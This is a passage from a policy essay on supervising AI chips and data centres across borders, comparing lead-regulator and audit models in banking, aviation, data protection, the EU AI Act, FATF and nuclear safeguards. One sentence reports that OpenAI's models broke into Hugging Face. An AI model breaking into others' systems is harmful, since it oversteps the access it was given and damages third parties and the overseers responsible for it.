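Philosophers often distinguish offers from threats by whether refusing leaves someone worse off than before. If S offers H new chips in return for a customer list, H is no worse off if it refuses. But if H has already built its data centres around American chips, and S then makes replacements depend on a new demand, refusing leaves H worse off. The same applies when S threatens H's unrelated exports, as the Bureau of Industry and Security did in the November rule.

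The critics seem right about such threats, but not about conditions in general. S has a fair claim to know what happens to the chips it sells, and T to know about the services it lets in. The claim is weaker when the penalty falls on some other trade, when the terms change after H has come to depend on the chips, or when S demands records it would refuse to give about its own data centres. The audit agreement does well on the first point, because the Board asked about the accounts of companies that were selling shares to Americans, and the penalty was the loss of that market. Outsiders cannot judge the Gulf agreements in this way until the governments and companies involved publish the terms.

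## Lead regulators and shared supervision

Chip licences and conditions on sale can make one operator answerable to several governments, whose regulators may duplicate each other's work or each leave it to the others. Banking, aviation, data protection and now European AI law address this with a lead regulator, which has primary responsibility while the others keep narrower powers. Each of these systems has had serious problems, for different reasons.

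### Banking: the home state watches the whole group

In June 1974, the German bank Herstatt failed partway through a day's currency trading, and foreign banks that had already paid it did not receive the dollars they were owed. Central bankers from a group of rich countries then set up the Basel Committee of bank supervisors. *The Operation of Supervisory Colleges in EU Banking Supervision* explains that the committee's first task was to agree on who was responsible for supervising international banks. The result was its 1975 *Report on the supervision of banks' foreign establishments*, known as the Concordat.

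The Basel Committee rewrote the Concordat after the Italian bank Banco Ambrosiano collapsed in 1982. Much of the trouble was in a Luxembourg holding company that neither Italian nor Luxembourg supervisors treated as their responsibility. The new version, *Principles for the Supervision of Banks' Foreign Establishments* (1983), requires that every foreign office of a bank have a supervisor and that the supervision be adequate. Which supervisor leads depends on the legal form of the office and on the risk.

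| Foreign office | Solvency: can it cover its losses? | Liquidity: can it pay what is due now? |
|---|---|---|
| Branch, legally part of the parent bank | Mainly the home state | Mainly the host state |
| Subsidiary, a separate company that the bank controls | Both | Mainly the host state |
| Joint venture of several owners | Normally the state of incorporation | The state of incorporation |

The home state is best placed to judge whether a branch is solvent, because a branch is solvent only if the whole bank is. Whether the branch has enough cash in a given week depends partly on the local money market, which the host state knows better. The home state also supervises the group's risks and capital worldwide (consolidated supervision). The host must tell the home state immediately about serious problems in a local office, and the home state must warn the host about trouble at the parent that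 could spread.

The Concordat has no judge to settle disputes. A home state that thinks the host is supervising a bank poorly can extend its own supervision or discourage the bank from staying there. A host that distrusts the home state can impose conditions on the bank or keep it out. The Concordat's terms were recommendations, and some countries' bank secrecy laws hindered them.

The structure of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) defeated these arrangements. Its holding company and one of its two main banks were registered in Luxembourg, the other main bank was registered in the Cayman Islands, and its managers worked in London. Luxembourg did not supervise the whole group because BCCI did little banking there. The Caymans barely regulated the banks they licensed, and the Bank of England regarded BCCI as a foreign bank. BCCI also used a different auditor for each half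 of the group. *The Regulators*, a chapter of the US Senate's report on the affair, concluded that no regulator had a picture of the whole bank or considered it primarily its own problem.

One host regulator saw the danger early. In the 1970s, John Heimann, then New York State's chief banking regulator, blocked an attempt to buy a local bank for BCCI because BCCI had no central regulator and no consolidated accounts. BCCI later entered the United States by buying banks through front men.

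Supervisors from Luxembourg, Britain, Spain and Switzerland began meeting as a group, called a college, in July 1988, and others joined later. The college could pool only what its members were willing to share. In spring 1990, BCCI's auditors told the Bank of England about evidence of fraud and a massive shortfall in its accounts. The Bank kept this quiet while it arranged for Abu Dhabi, BCCI's main owner, to cover the losses. According to *The Regulators*, the Bank also withheld information that the US Federal Reserve had requested, delaying the American investigation by about eight months. The Bank let BCCI move its headquarters and records to Abu Dhabi, where British and American investigators could not get the records.

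Regulators closed BCCI, a bank with about a million depositors, in July 1991, after a Manhattan prosecutor had begun a criminal investigation. A British inquiry under Lord Justice Bingham found that the Bank of England had relied for too long on Luxembourg to lead the bank's supervision (Hansard, 1992). The regulator with the most information also had a reason to hide it, since news of the fraud would have brought down a bank it was trying to save. A state might have a similar reason to hide that its biggest cloud company had rented chips to an attacker.

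The Basel Committee responded with its *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992). Both the home and the host state have to consent before a bank opens an office abroad, and they should first agree that each can collect information from its own banks' offices in the other's territory. The host has to judge whether the home supervisor is capable, based on its legal powers, its administrative practices and past dealings with it. If the home supervisor falls short and is not working to improve, the host can refuse the bank or admit it and supervise the local business by itself. A regulator that says nothing has accepted the Concordat's division of duties, so it cannot argue after a collapse that it thought the other was in charge.

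Colleges have since become routine for large banks, and the home supervisor usually chairs them. In the EU, a college normally has four months to agree on how much capital a group needs. If it can't agree, the home supervisor decides for the group and each host decides for its local subsidiaries, unless one of them takes the dispute to the European Banking Authority for a binding settlement.

Iceland's banks failed in 2008 even though it was clear which state led their supervision. One of them, Landsbanki, had used branches in Britain and the Netherlands to offer internet savings accounts called Icesave. Under European rules, Iceland supervised the branches' solvency and insured their deposits. By 2008, the assets of Iceland's three largest banks were about ten times the country's annual output. All three collapsed within a week in October. More than 400,000 Icesave customers lost access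 to their money, and Iceland's deposit insurance fund could not pay them.

Britain froze Landsbanki's assets under an anti-terrorism law, and the British and Dutch governments themselves compensated the savers. When they asked Iceland to repay them, Icelandic voters rejected the terms in two referendums. A European court ruled in 2013 that Iceland had not broken the deposit insurance rules, and Landsbanki's liquidators later repaid the claims from the bank's remaining assets.

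Customers of similar British accounts at Kaupthing, another Icelandic bank, fared better because the bank ran those accounts through a British subsidiary. Britain therefore supervised and insured the accounts, and the authorities quickly transferred them to the Dutch bank ING. A host therefore has good reason to ask for a local company, with its own records and managers, when the home state is small compared with the business it is supposed to supervise.

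### Aviation: a written transfer for each aircraft

Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on international aviation, the state where an aircraft is registered answers for its airworthiness and its crew's licences. The state where the airline has its principal place of business supervises the airline's operations. The Bermuda Civil Aviation Authority (2025) calls these the state of registry and the state of the operator. (The operator here is an airline, not a data-centre company.)

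Leased aircraft often fly for airlines outside the country where they are registered. An owner may choose to register an aircraft in Bermuda and lease it for years to an airline on another continent, so Bermuda's inspectors have to travel to see it. An airline that leases from several countries may have to follow different maintenance rules for identical aircraft, which AviationPros' *Article 83 bis* describes as expensive and a possible source of serious mistakes.

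Article 83 bis, an amendment to the Convention, lets the state of registry transfer some or all of these duties to the airline's state. The two governments sign an agreement that identifies the aircraft and the duties. They register it with the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, or notify the other states concerned directly. The state of registry is no longer responsible for the duties it has transferred, and other parties to the amendment have to accept the change. The aircraft must carry a certified summary of the agreement, as ICAO (2026) explains in its training material. An inspector at any airport can therefore check which state is responsible for each duty.

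The state of registry keeps some work after the transfer, which in similar ICAO material includes monitoring how well the other state carries out its oversight. The airline's state has to report back and cannot pass on the transferred duties without the state of registry's agreement. If the two states disagree about the Convention and negotiation fails, either can take the dispute to ICAO's Council and then appeal to an international court. That process is slow, so threatening to end the agreement is usually more practical.

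States adopted the amendment in 1980. It attracted little opposition but did not enter into force until June 1997. By October 2015 it had 166 parties, according to ICAO's *Safety Aspects of Economic Liberalization and Article 83 bis* (2015).

Transfers also depend on the two states staying on good terms. By early 2022, Bermuda had transferred to Russia its oversight of more than 700 aircraft leased to Russian airlines. After Russia invaded Ukraine, sanctions cut the airlines off from Western spare parts and technical support. In March 2022, Bermuda said it could no longer be confident that the aircraft were airworthy and suspended their certificates, but it could not ground aircraft inside Russia. Russia put many of the aircraft on its own register and kept flying them, although the Convention forbids registering an aircraft in two states at once.

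The power to cancel would be more useful to H. If H let O lead on a data centre and later lost confidence in O, H's own officials could still inspect the building or shut it down, because it would be in H.

### Data protection: one authority for most of Big Tech

Under the EU's GDPR, a company that processes personal data in several member states deals mainly with one regulator, its lead authority, so the system is called the one-stop shop. The lead authority is the regulator of the country where the company has its main establishment in the Union, normally its central administration there.

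People can still complain to the regulator in their own country, which becomes a "concerned" authority and passes the case to the lead. The lead investigates and sends a draft decision to the concerned authorities, which have four weeks to object. If the lead rejects a valid objection, the European Data Protection Board, where all the national regulators sit, decides by a two-thirds majority, normally within one or two months. If it can't reach that majority in time, a simple majority is enough. The lead then has to issue a final decision that follows the Board's.

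Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok all have their main European establishments in Ireland. By the end of 2021, Ireland's Data Protection Commission had received about 970 cross-border complaints as lead regulator and had concluded about 65% of them. Ten companies accounted for 86% of the complaints. The Board settled nine disputes by binding decision up to the end of 2023, and eight of them were about draft decisions by the Irish regulator.

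In two of the eight, which began together, most of the time passed before there was a draft decision. On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect, campaigners complained that Facebook and Instagram were forcing users to accept personalised advertising. Ireland circulated its drafts more than three years later, in October 2021. It largely accepted Meta's legal argument and proposed much smaller fines than other regulators wanted. The Board overruled Ireland in December 2022, and Ireland fined Meta €390 million at the end of that month. The GDPR set deadlines for objecting and voting, but none for producing a draft.

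Critics suspect Ireland of going easy on companies that provide many of its jobs and much of its tax revenue. The Board has repeatedly made Irish findings tougher, which gives the critics some support. But Ireland had also imposed about €4 billion in fines by mid-2025, more than any other EU country, and large companies contest almost every step. There is stronger evidence that Ireland was slow than that it favoured companies. Either way, a single office with too much work delayed enforcement for the whole Union.

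National regulators can act much faster when there is no lead authority. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data in ChatGPT, ten days after a leak of user data. OpenAI had no establishment in the Union at the time, so it had no lead authority and faced the prospect of separate investigations in many countries. It later opened an establishment in Dublin, and Ireland's regulator became its lead authority. Companies can therefore influence who supervises them through their choice of where to set up in the Union.

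In an emergency, a concerned authority can also act alone for up to three months, but only on its own territory. Norway, which follows the GDPR without being in the EU, did this in July 2023, banning Meta from using personal data for behavioural advertising without consent. It then asked the Board for an urgent decision, and in October the Board told Ireland to extend the ban to the whole area. That was three and a half months after Norway's order. The original complaints had taken four and a half years, but that case had already settled much of the law.

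The EU has adopted a procedural regulation to speed up the lead authorities. McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement* attributes much of the delay to differences between national procedures. The new rules cover complaints and investigations that begin after 2 April 2027, according to Matheson's *New era for cross-border GDPR enforcement*. The lead authority will normally have 15 months to produce a draft, with up to 12 more for complex cases. Even the 27-month maximum would have brought the Facebook drafts forward by more than a year.

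The regulation also requires the lead regulator to consult the others earlier, by sending them a summary of the main issues before it reaches a conclusion. The European Parliament's *Further specifying procedural rules* describes a shared electronic file that other regulators could use when they prepare objections. Involving them earlier may prove as useful as the deadlines. In the Facebook case, the other regulators received a finished draft after three years and then had four weeks to object.

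### AI: Brussels leads on models, the member states on most systems

Hacker and colleagues count the GDPR among laws that long failed to achieve their aims because regulators under-enforced them against big technology companies. They think the EU was wise to centralise supervision of general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, since 27 countries would otherwise have competed for the same few experts. The AI Office supervises these models. National market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale in their countries, supervise most AI systems, the finished products that companies build on models.

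Many companies make both a model and a product that uses it, so the division is not always obvious. Article 75 of the original Act (*EU AI Act*) gave the AI Office powers over a system when the same company had developed both the model and the system, without making those powers explicitly exclusive. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, settles whether they are exclusive.

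| What needs supervision | Who leads after the July 2026 amendments |
|---|---|
| General-purpose AI models | AI Office |
| Systems that a developer, or another company in its group, builds on its own model | AI Office, with exceptions |
| AI in the largest online platforms and search engines | AI Office |
| Other AI systems | National authorities |
| Use of a system by a company outside the provider's group | National authorities |

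The exceptions in the second row include critical infrastructure, the justice system, certain police and bank systems, and products that already have safety regulators, such as medical devices. The AI Office supervises a chatbot that OpenAI builds on its own model, while Portugal supervises one that a Portuguese company builds on the same model. If a hospital uses OpenAI's chatbot, the AI Office supervises OpenAI and the national authority supervises the hospital.

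The amendments also give the AI Office most of the powers a lead regulator needs over these systems. It can enter business premises in the Union, order companies to keep data, and impose fines. It can ask for information by simple request, which the company may decline, or require it by a binding decision. It has to tell the authority in the company's member state before an inspection, and can ask national authorities to inspect on its behalf.

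A national authority that suspects a violation in the AI Office's area can send a reasoned request for action. The AI Office has up to four months to say that it will act or explain why it won't. The national authority gets no vote on the answer, unlike a regulator on the Data Protection Board. Its government could in principle sue the Commission in the EU's court, but that would take far longer than most AI incidents last. The Commission settles disputes between national authorities, such as when one country restricts an AI system and another objects within three months.

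The rule on reporting incidents has a gap that would affect a country like T. Providers of high-risk systems under the AI Office's supervision will have to report serious incidents to the Office, which must promptly pass the relevant information to the member state where the provider or its representative is based. If an American provider's representative is in Dublin and the victims are in Lisbon, the amended article guarantees that Ireland will be told, but doesn't guarantee that Portugal will. The AI Office could still tell Portugal voluntarily.

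The main problem so far is that many of the national authorities do not exist yet. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate them, but most were behind schedule a week before the deadline, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (2025). In March 2026, the Commission's list had official contact points for only eight of the 27 countries (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). In June 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the designations, counted nine countries that had named both required authorities, one to supervise AI systems and one to approve the bodies that certify them. Twelve had partly completed the designations, and six had named neither authority. Germany, the largest member, was among the twelve because its parliament had not yet passed the necessary law.

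Designation can also be incomplete. Denmark is one of the nine, and its law took effect in August 2025. But a year later, the Danish newspaper B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had still not named a national supervisor. The article was about transparency rules that had just come into force, which the earlier law may not have covered.

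Governments' delay in appointing national authorities has also affected companies' duties. The July amendments postponed most rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 or August 2028, and the missing authorities were one of the stated reasons.

The AI Office is small. In July, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff. Eight think tanks have asked the Commission to increase this to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). The July amendments promise the AI Office adequate resources, subject to the normal budget process. Comparable staff numbers for the national authorities are hard to find, and a country can designate an authority without hiring anyone who understands AI models.

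Centralising supervision did not give the AI Office early warning that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who helped lead the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. The AI Office's enforcement powers began only a few weeks later, in August. It sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

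In November, the Commission followed up by asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes these questions and a request, made in an open letter, that the EU build the capacity to verify what developers declare. The AI Office is doing what a lead regulator should do, but three months after its first requests it was still asking the companies how many incidents there had been.

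### Who should lead in the running case

Under the division proposed earlier, O leads on monitoring the customer and D leads on questions about the model. But BCCI shows why O should not be defined by a registered address. An operator could register in one country, manage its data centres from a second and keep its customer accounts in a third. The lead should be the state where managers decide whom to serve and can open the customer accounts. If an operator's structure makes it impossible to identify that state, H should refuse it permission to open, as Heimann did in New York.

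H and O should settle this before the data centre starts work, in a short agreement like those states use for aircraft. It would specify the site, O's duties and the powers H keeps. A public register of these agreements would let T's investigators look up the data centre and find the right regulator within minutes. If H and O signed nothing, O would by default be responsible for the accounts and H for the building, and neither could later claim a misunderstanding.

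H should know which checks O requires, how many customers at the site O has examined in the past year, and whom to call at night. It does not need a copy of every customer file. O should tell H immediately if it learns of serious misuse at the site or opens an investigation there, and should delay only in the rare case that the suspect might work for H's government. O should also tell H if it loses the staff or the legal powers to do its job. The Concordat similarly asks a host to say if it cannot supervise a bank, though most regulators will be reluctant to admit this.

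Deadlines should depend on whether the harm is still going on. Under the four-month rule for the AI Office, an attacker who rented chips for one month could be gone for three before O said whether it would investigate. During an attack, O should have 24 hours to answer a reasoned request from H or T. Under the EU's e-Evidence Regulation, companies already have to produce data within eight hours in an emergency, which would leave O 16 hours to read the customer's file and decide whether the operator must cut the customer off. O should also order the operator at the start to keep its logs, since a later investigation will depend on them.

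If no attack is under way, 30 days seems enough for O to decide whether to investigate, tell H, and share a first summary. A full finding on whether the operator broke the rules could reasonably take the 15 months that the GDPR will allow. A shorter limit would probably produce careless findings, and the customer should already be off the machines before the finding is due. Both time limits are judgements based on related fields, as no regulator has tried them on AI operators.

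H and O will sometimes disagree about whether to cut a customer off. Inside the EU, a vote of all the regulators could settle the dispute, because they answer to a common court. Independent states need another remedy, since the United States is unlikely to accept being outvoted on how to supervise Amazon. If O refuses to act or misses the 24-hour deadline, H should be able to suspend the customer's access at the site for up to three months, as Norway did with Meta's advertising. O would have to publish its reasons for refusing, with the customer's name removed. This temporary power would not solve the bigger problem of a lead regulator that keeps failing.

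Before H agrees to any of this, it should also check whether O has enough staff to supervise the business that O's operators do abroad. American regulators could afford to supervise American cloud companies in H, though they might have little incentive to do it well when the victims are in T. A small home state may have the incentive but not the money. A few companies like Megaspeed, the Singapore firm that provides compute from data centres abroad, could outgrow their home regulator as Iceland's banks did. O could charge its operators a fee that rises with the number of chips they run abroad. If O still could not hire enough inspectors, H should require operators to set up a local subsidiary that keeps its own customer accounts, and H should be the lead regulator.

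## International checks on national regulators

Suppose H has let O lead the monitoring of the operator. A year later, O's regulator reports that it examined 400 of the operator's customers and found nothing wrong. H cannot tell whether the customers were honest or the examiners were careless. T has even less information, since it never signed an agreement with O.

An outside body could check O's regulator in two ways. It could audit the regulator by reading O's laws, counting the regulator's inspectors and asking what they did about the last operator that broke the rules. International bodies for aviation and money laundering work this way. The outside body could also repeat some of the regulator's measurements, for example by counting the chips in a data centre after O has reported the total, much as nuclear inspectors count fuel. The best-developed proposal for AI relies mainly on audits.

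### Certifying states instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whether each state's regulatory system meets agreed standards, an approach called jurisdictional certification. Each state's own regulator would oversee individual companies. AI that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services would be exempt.

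Member states would agree on minimum standards, and each would then write them into its own law. The standards could include licensing requirements. The organisation would assess each state's law and its regulator's ability to enforce it.

| What needs a licence | Threshold suggested in 2023 | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Developing and deploying a frontier model | 10²⁴ operations in training | Describe the training method, data and hardware in advance; evaluate the risks; control access to the finished model |
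| AI firms | An unspecified amount of training compute | Secure the firm's systems; follow guidance on sharing models; show past compliance |
| Data centres and their operators | 1,000 data-centre chips | Account for all chips bought; refuse unlicensed firms and projects; report customers who train frontier models or put them to high-risk uses |

Trager and colleagues offered these numbers as examples, and the first, 10²⁴ operations, now looks low. On the assumptions used earlier for the H100, about 380 chips could perform that many in 90 days. The EU's threshold is ten times higher, and President Biden's was a hundred times higher. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ in other proposed agreements. The limit of 1,000 chips has held up better, since the American rule on remote access set a similar limit three years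 later.

In the running case, the attacker rents a hundred chips in a data centre that would need a licence. The operator would have to report high-risk uses of frontier models, but it usually cannot see what its customers are computing. Certification would therefore help the hospitals mainly by confirming that someone in O reads the operator's customer records.

Certified states would enforce the scheme through trade. They would refuse imports of products whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to export chips to those states. Trager and colleagues argue that the safety and security exceptions in trade law allow this. They also suggest certifying only states that impose both restrictions. Punishing a state usually takes political effort, and each government hopes that another will make it. With this requirement, punishment would be automatic, and governments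 would have to act to prevent it. But the requirement would make it harder to get states to sign, and if one large market left, others might follow.

The import ban looks like the weakest part. A customs officer can recognise a chip but can't tell whether a car's engineers used a model from an uncertified state. Trager and colleagues concede that software is hard to control and that export rules would have to evolve. The chip ban is more practical, but the United States would hold most of the power to apply it.

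States that cannot afford a capable regulator could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them. Its staff would do the technical work, and the state would impose any penalties. This would suit an H with no engineers, or a small home state whose operators have grown too large for its regulator to monitor. It might also make the results more credible. Trager and colleagues recall that Hans Blix, when he led the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), compared its inspections to those of a lift company, because an inspection by the building's owner would not reassure people.

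They left open whether the organisation should belong to the UN. The leading AI states might get reserved seats on its board, as the leading nuclear states do at the IAEA. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter summary, Trager, Kreps and Harack say a few major players could start the organisation.

### Keeping secrets at home

To judge whether a frontier model is safe, a regulator may need to know how the developer trained it. If international staff inspected every leading company, governments would worry about who else learned the training methods. Trager and colleagues note a common belief that some states used the IAEA to acquire nuclear know-how. Under their scheme, the developer's national regulator would examine the developer, and international auditors would examine that regulator. The auditors would see the regulator's procedures and staffing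 but would have little need to see the model.

Some information could still leak through the standards. If a developer found a way to train equally capable models with a tenth of the compute, regulators would want to lower the threshold, and the change would reveal to rivals that someone had made an advance. A state could recommend the new threshold without explaining it, but other states would then have less reason to accept it. The IAEA's precautions for handling secret intelligence from its members are a partial solution.

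The drawback of this protection is that auditors who stay away from companies have to rely on what the regulator shows them, and a regulator can have excellent procedures that its staff don't follow.

### Other proposals, and what auditors would find today

No government has adopted the scheme, and later writers have proposed certifying other things. Scholefield and colleagues would have a network of national AI safety institutes oversee audits of the models themselves, as well as of developers' security and management. The network could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. These audits would let it examine the danger much more closely, but would also give it much more access to developers' secrets. Scholefield and colleagues also quote a warning from Britain's AI Security Institute that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. Trager's licences would have the same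 problem, because regulators would depend on the same evaluations. A state's certificate would mean only that its regulator is competent.

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) favours certifying AI systems through accredited private bodies. Two networks of accreditation organisations, IAF and ILAC, already help countries recognise one another's certificates for other products. Extending these networks to AI would probably be quicker than founding a new international organisation. But certification does not address customers who download a model and rent chips to run it.

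Researchers have also begun to grade states without waiting for a treaty. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses, among other things, whether a jurisdiction has signed an AI cooperation arrangement with another country and whether it has taken part in joint investigations or shared information since 2024. Criteria like these don't distinguish a regulator that has helped with one investigation from one that has helped with fifty.

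A first round of certification would mostly identify missing laws, because many jurisdictions have few rules for auditors to check. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* records no instrument on reporting serious AI incidents in Canada, Taiwan or the United Arab Emirates, which is about to host some of the largest AI data centres in the world. It records only sector-specific rules in Brazil, South Korea and Britain.

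### What aviation audits measure

ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, has audited national aviation authorities since 1999. Its auditors look at eight parts of a state's safety system, from the basic aviation law to the way inspectors follow up on problems. They ask up to 790 standard questions and mark each answer satisfactory or not:

score = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

A state's audit score is the percentage of applicable questions it answers satisfactorily, so 490 satisfactory answers to 700 applicable questions gives a score of 70%. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* gives the average scores of 159 states at two points ten years apart.

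| Part of the system | 2014 | 2024 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9% | 78.3% | +4.4 |
| Detailed regulations | 65.8% | 74.9% | +9.1 |
| Organisation and funding | 60.8% | 72.6% | +11.8 |
| Qualified staff | 48.5% | 63.2% | +14.7 |
| Technical guidance | 63.8% | 71.7% | +7.9 |
| Licensing and approvals | 69.4% | 74.0% | +4.6 |
| Surveillance | 58.6% | 63.1% | +4.5 |
| Resolving safety problems | 55.1% | 57.1% | +2.0 |

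The overall average rose from 62.5% to 68.7%. States improved more at setting up their systems (the first five rows, up 9.6 points on average) than at using them (the last three, up 3.7). In West and Central Africa, states now score 83% on aviation law but 36% on resolving safety problems. One possible explanation is that states set up systems mainly to satisfy auditors. Another is that a state needs laws and staff before it can inspect anyone, so practice may improve later, although the delay is discouraging after 25 years of audits.

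It is also unclear how much the audits themselves achieved. Among states that ICAO audited more than once, 50 scores rose, by an average of 21 points, and 39 fell, by an average of 15. ICAO takes this as a sign that its programme works, although many scores fell and there is no comparison group of states without audits. ICAO also shows that there have been far fewer fatal accidents since 1999 than the earlier accident rate and the growth in traffic would predict, but it acknowledges that better technology contributed. An ICAO report that the Flight Safety Foundation summarised in about 2011 found that states' scores correlate with their accident rates, but wealth may explain the correlation, because rich countries can afford both good inspectors and modern aircraft.

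A single audit score may say little about the quality of a regulator. New Zealand scored 70.05% in its 2025 audit, lower than its previous score, although the auditors found no significant safety issues (Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand, 2026). *Nigeria Records Improved Aviation Safety Performance* (Izuora, 2026) reports that Nigeria's score rose from 70.12% in 2023 to 91.45% in April 2026. Nigeria's new score came from a validation mission, in which ICAO checks whether a state has corrected earlier faults. Such a visit can raise a score much more easily than lower it. The 21-point gap between the two countries therefore probably reflects the type of visit more than the quality of their regulators.

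Audits are also infrequent. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) lists 20 audits and related activities in 2025, and seven postponements. At that rate, visiting all 193 member states would take nearly ten years. ICAO recorded 2,862 new faults in 2025 and closed 985. By the end of 2024, it had never audited six states, including Somalia and Yemen. ICAO is considering time limits on old results, and has trained more than 110 auditors to tell whether a written procedure is used in practice.

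A ten-year cycle would be far too slow for AI. In about five years, Johor's data-centre industry grew from almost nothing to one of the largest in Asia. An auditor could instead visit a regulator whenever the number of chips it supervises doubles.

### The American rating of foreign regulators

Unlike ICAO, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can stop a plane from flying, and it has run its own assessments of foreign aviation authorities since 1992. According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2024), two-thirds of the authorities it first assessed fell short of their international obligations.

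The FAA uses ICAO's standards but gives countries only two ratings, Category 1 for a pass and Category 2 for a fail. Under the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*, airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing flights to the United States, under closer FAA surveillance, but cannot add new ones with their own aircraft and crews. Broderick's *FAA Eyes Changes To Foreign Civil Aviation Authority Audit Program* reports that in 2024 the FAA rated 78 countries in Category 1 and five in Category 2.

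Governments want the higher rating. Kazakhstan hosted a five-day FAA audit in autumn 2026 because its flag carrier, Air Astana, hopes to fly to the United States (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Completes Safety Audit of Kazakhstan Aviation System*). Failure can lead to restrictions, as it did for Thailand in 2015, when ICAO publicly flagged a significant safety concern there, Japan, South Korea and China restricted new Thai flights, and the FAA lowered the country's rating. Thailand created a new regulator and re-examined its airlines. ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017, but the FAA did not restore the top rating until 2025.

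Mexico's improvements have not lasted. The FAA downgraded Mexico's safety rating in 2010 and again in 2021, and later restored it each time. In October 2026, The Rio Times' *US Audit Flags 21 Gaps in Mexico Air Safety* reported that the country had until December to fix 21 faults in its oversight. American auditors are due back on 16 December, and a downgrade could come as early as February, according to *FAA-Herabstufung*, a report on the German site airliners.de. The same report says the government promised its aviation authority a bigger budget and 100 more operational staff. El Financiero's *¿Adiós a la categoría 1?* (2026) reports an admission that the same failures have recurred for 15 years.

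The threat to Mexico's flights has repeatedly brought the country's aviation regulator more money and attention, at least for a while. Mexico seems to improve when the FAA is about to visit and slip back afterwards. An AI auditor would need to make some visits at short notice and keep checking after a state has passed.

Mexico's aviation authority has also classified the American audits for five years on national security grounds, according to El Financiero's *¿Categoría 1 aérea en riesgo?* (2026). AI regulators would have more plausible reasons for secrecy, since attackers could use an audit to find operators that nobody checks. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the scores and the number of unresolved faults immediately, and the details once the state had fixed the faults.

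The FAA examines a country's domestic flights only where they help it judge the country's oversight of flights connected with the United States. An American rating of AI regulators would probably be just as selective. The raters might find that O protects American hospitals well and say nothing about hospitals in T.

### Money laundering: reviews and the grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is even closer to Trager's proposal, because its reviewers assess whether regulators get results and its lists have economic consequences. The G7 founded it in 1989 to fight money laundering. Experts from other countries compare each state's laws with 40 recommendations and judge how well the state achieves 11 outcomes, such as preventing criminals from hiding behind companies. The recommendations include customer checks by banks, much like those proposed for operators.

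FATF can put states with serious failings on its grey list, officially called "jurisdictions under increased monitoring". These states agree on a plan with deadlines and leave the list once FATF is satisfied. A shorter black list covers the worst cases, and FATF asks its members to take countermeasures against some of them. Grey-listing carries no formal penalty, but banks take it into account. Kida and Paetzold, in a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, estimated that it reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of a country's economic output.

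The pressure changes laws. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries were quicker to make financing terrorism a crime. Trager and colleagues cite FATF's own figures, which show that 76% of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. Countries have done much worse at making the rules work in practice. In the same assessment, FATF found that about half of countries had adequate rules for identifying the real owners of companies, but only about a tenth were identifying them effectively.

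In a study published in 2012, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested these rules by posing as consultants who wanted to set up untraceable companies. They sent more than 7,400 emails to some 3,700 firms in 182 countries. Nearly half of the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification. Firms in tax havens, which FATF and its members had pressed hard for years, followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Pressure may have worked where governments applied it, but a country's reputation was a poor guide to whether its firms followed the rules.

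The United States failed FATF's standard on company ownership in its 2016 review. Congress passed a law in 2021 that required most small companies to report their owners to the Treasury, and in 2024 FATF raised the American rating. A year later, the Treasury exempted all domestic companies from the requirement. FATF never grey-listed the United States during these years, and banks would probably have kept doing business in New York if it had.

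FATF decides by consensus, so politics affects its lists. In 2021, India's foreign minister said that Pakistan was on the grey list because of India's efforts. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023, after the invasion of Ukraine, but did not put Russia on either list in 2023 or 2024, despite Ukraine's requests. Poor countries had long made up most of the grey list, and in 2024 FATF changed its criteria to focus on richer countries with larger financial sectors.

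These problems would be worse for an AI organisation. American regulators would do perhaps three-quarters of the monitoring under the division proposed earlier, so an audit of the United States would matter more than all the others combined. It would also be the easiest to ignore, because certified states could hardly threaten to cut off the country that supplies their chips. Auditors could do little about this imbalance, but they could gather evidence that American officials would find hard to dispute.

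### Nuclear safeguards: checking the figures themselves

The IAEA does not ask only whether a state has a competent nuclear regulator. Under the safeguards agreements that most states have signed, each government keeps accounts of its nuclear material and reports them to the IAEA. Inspectors then visit the facilities, compare the operators' books with the reports, count and weigh items, and take samples. Between visits they leave seals and cameras. The basic calculation is simple:

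missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − stock found now

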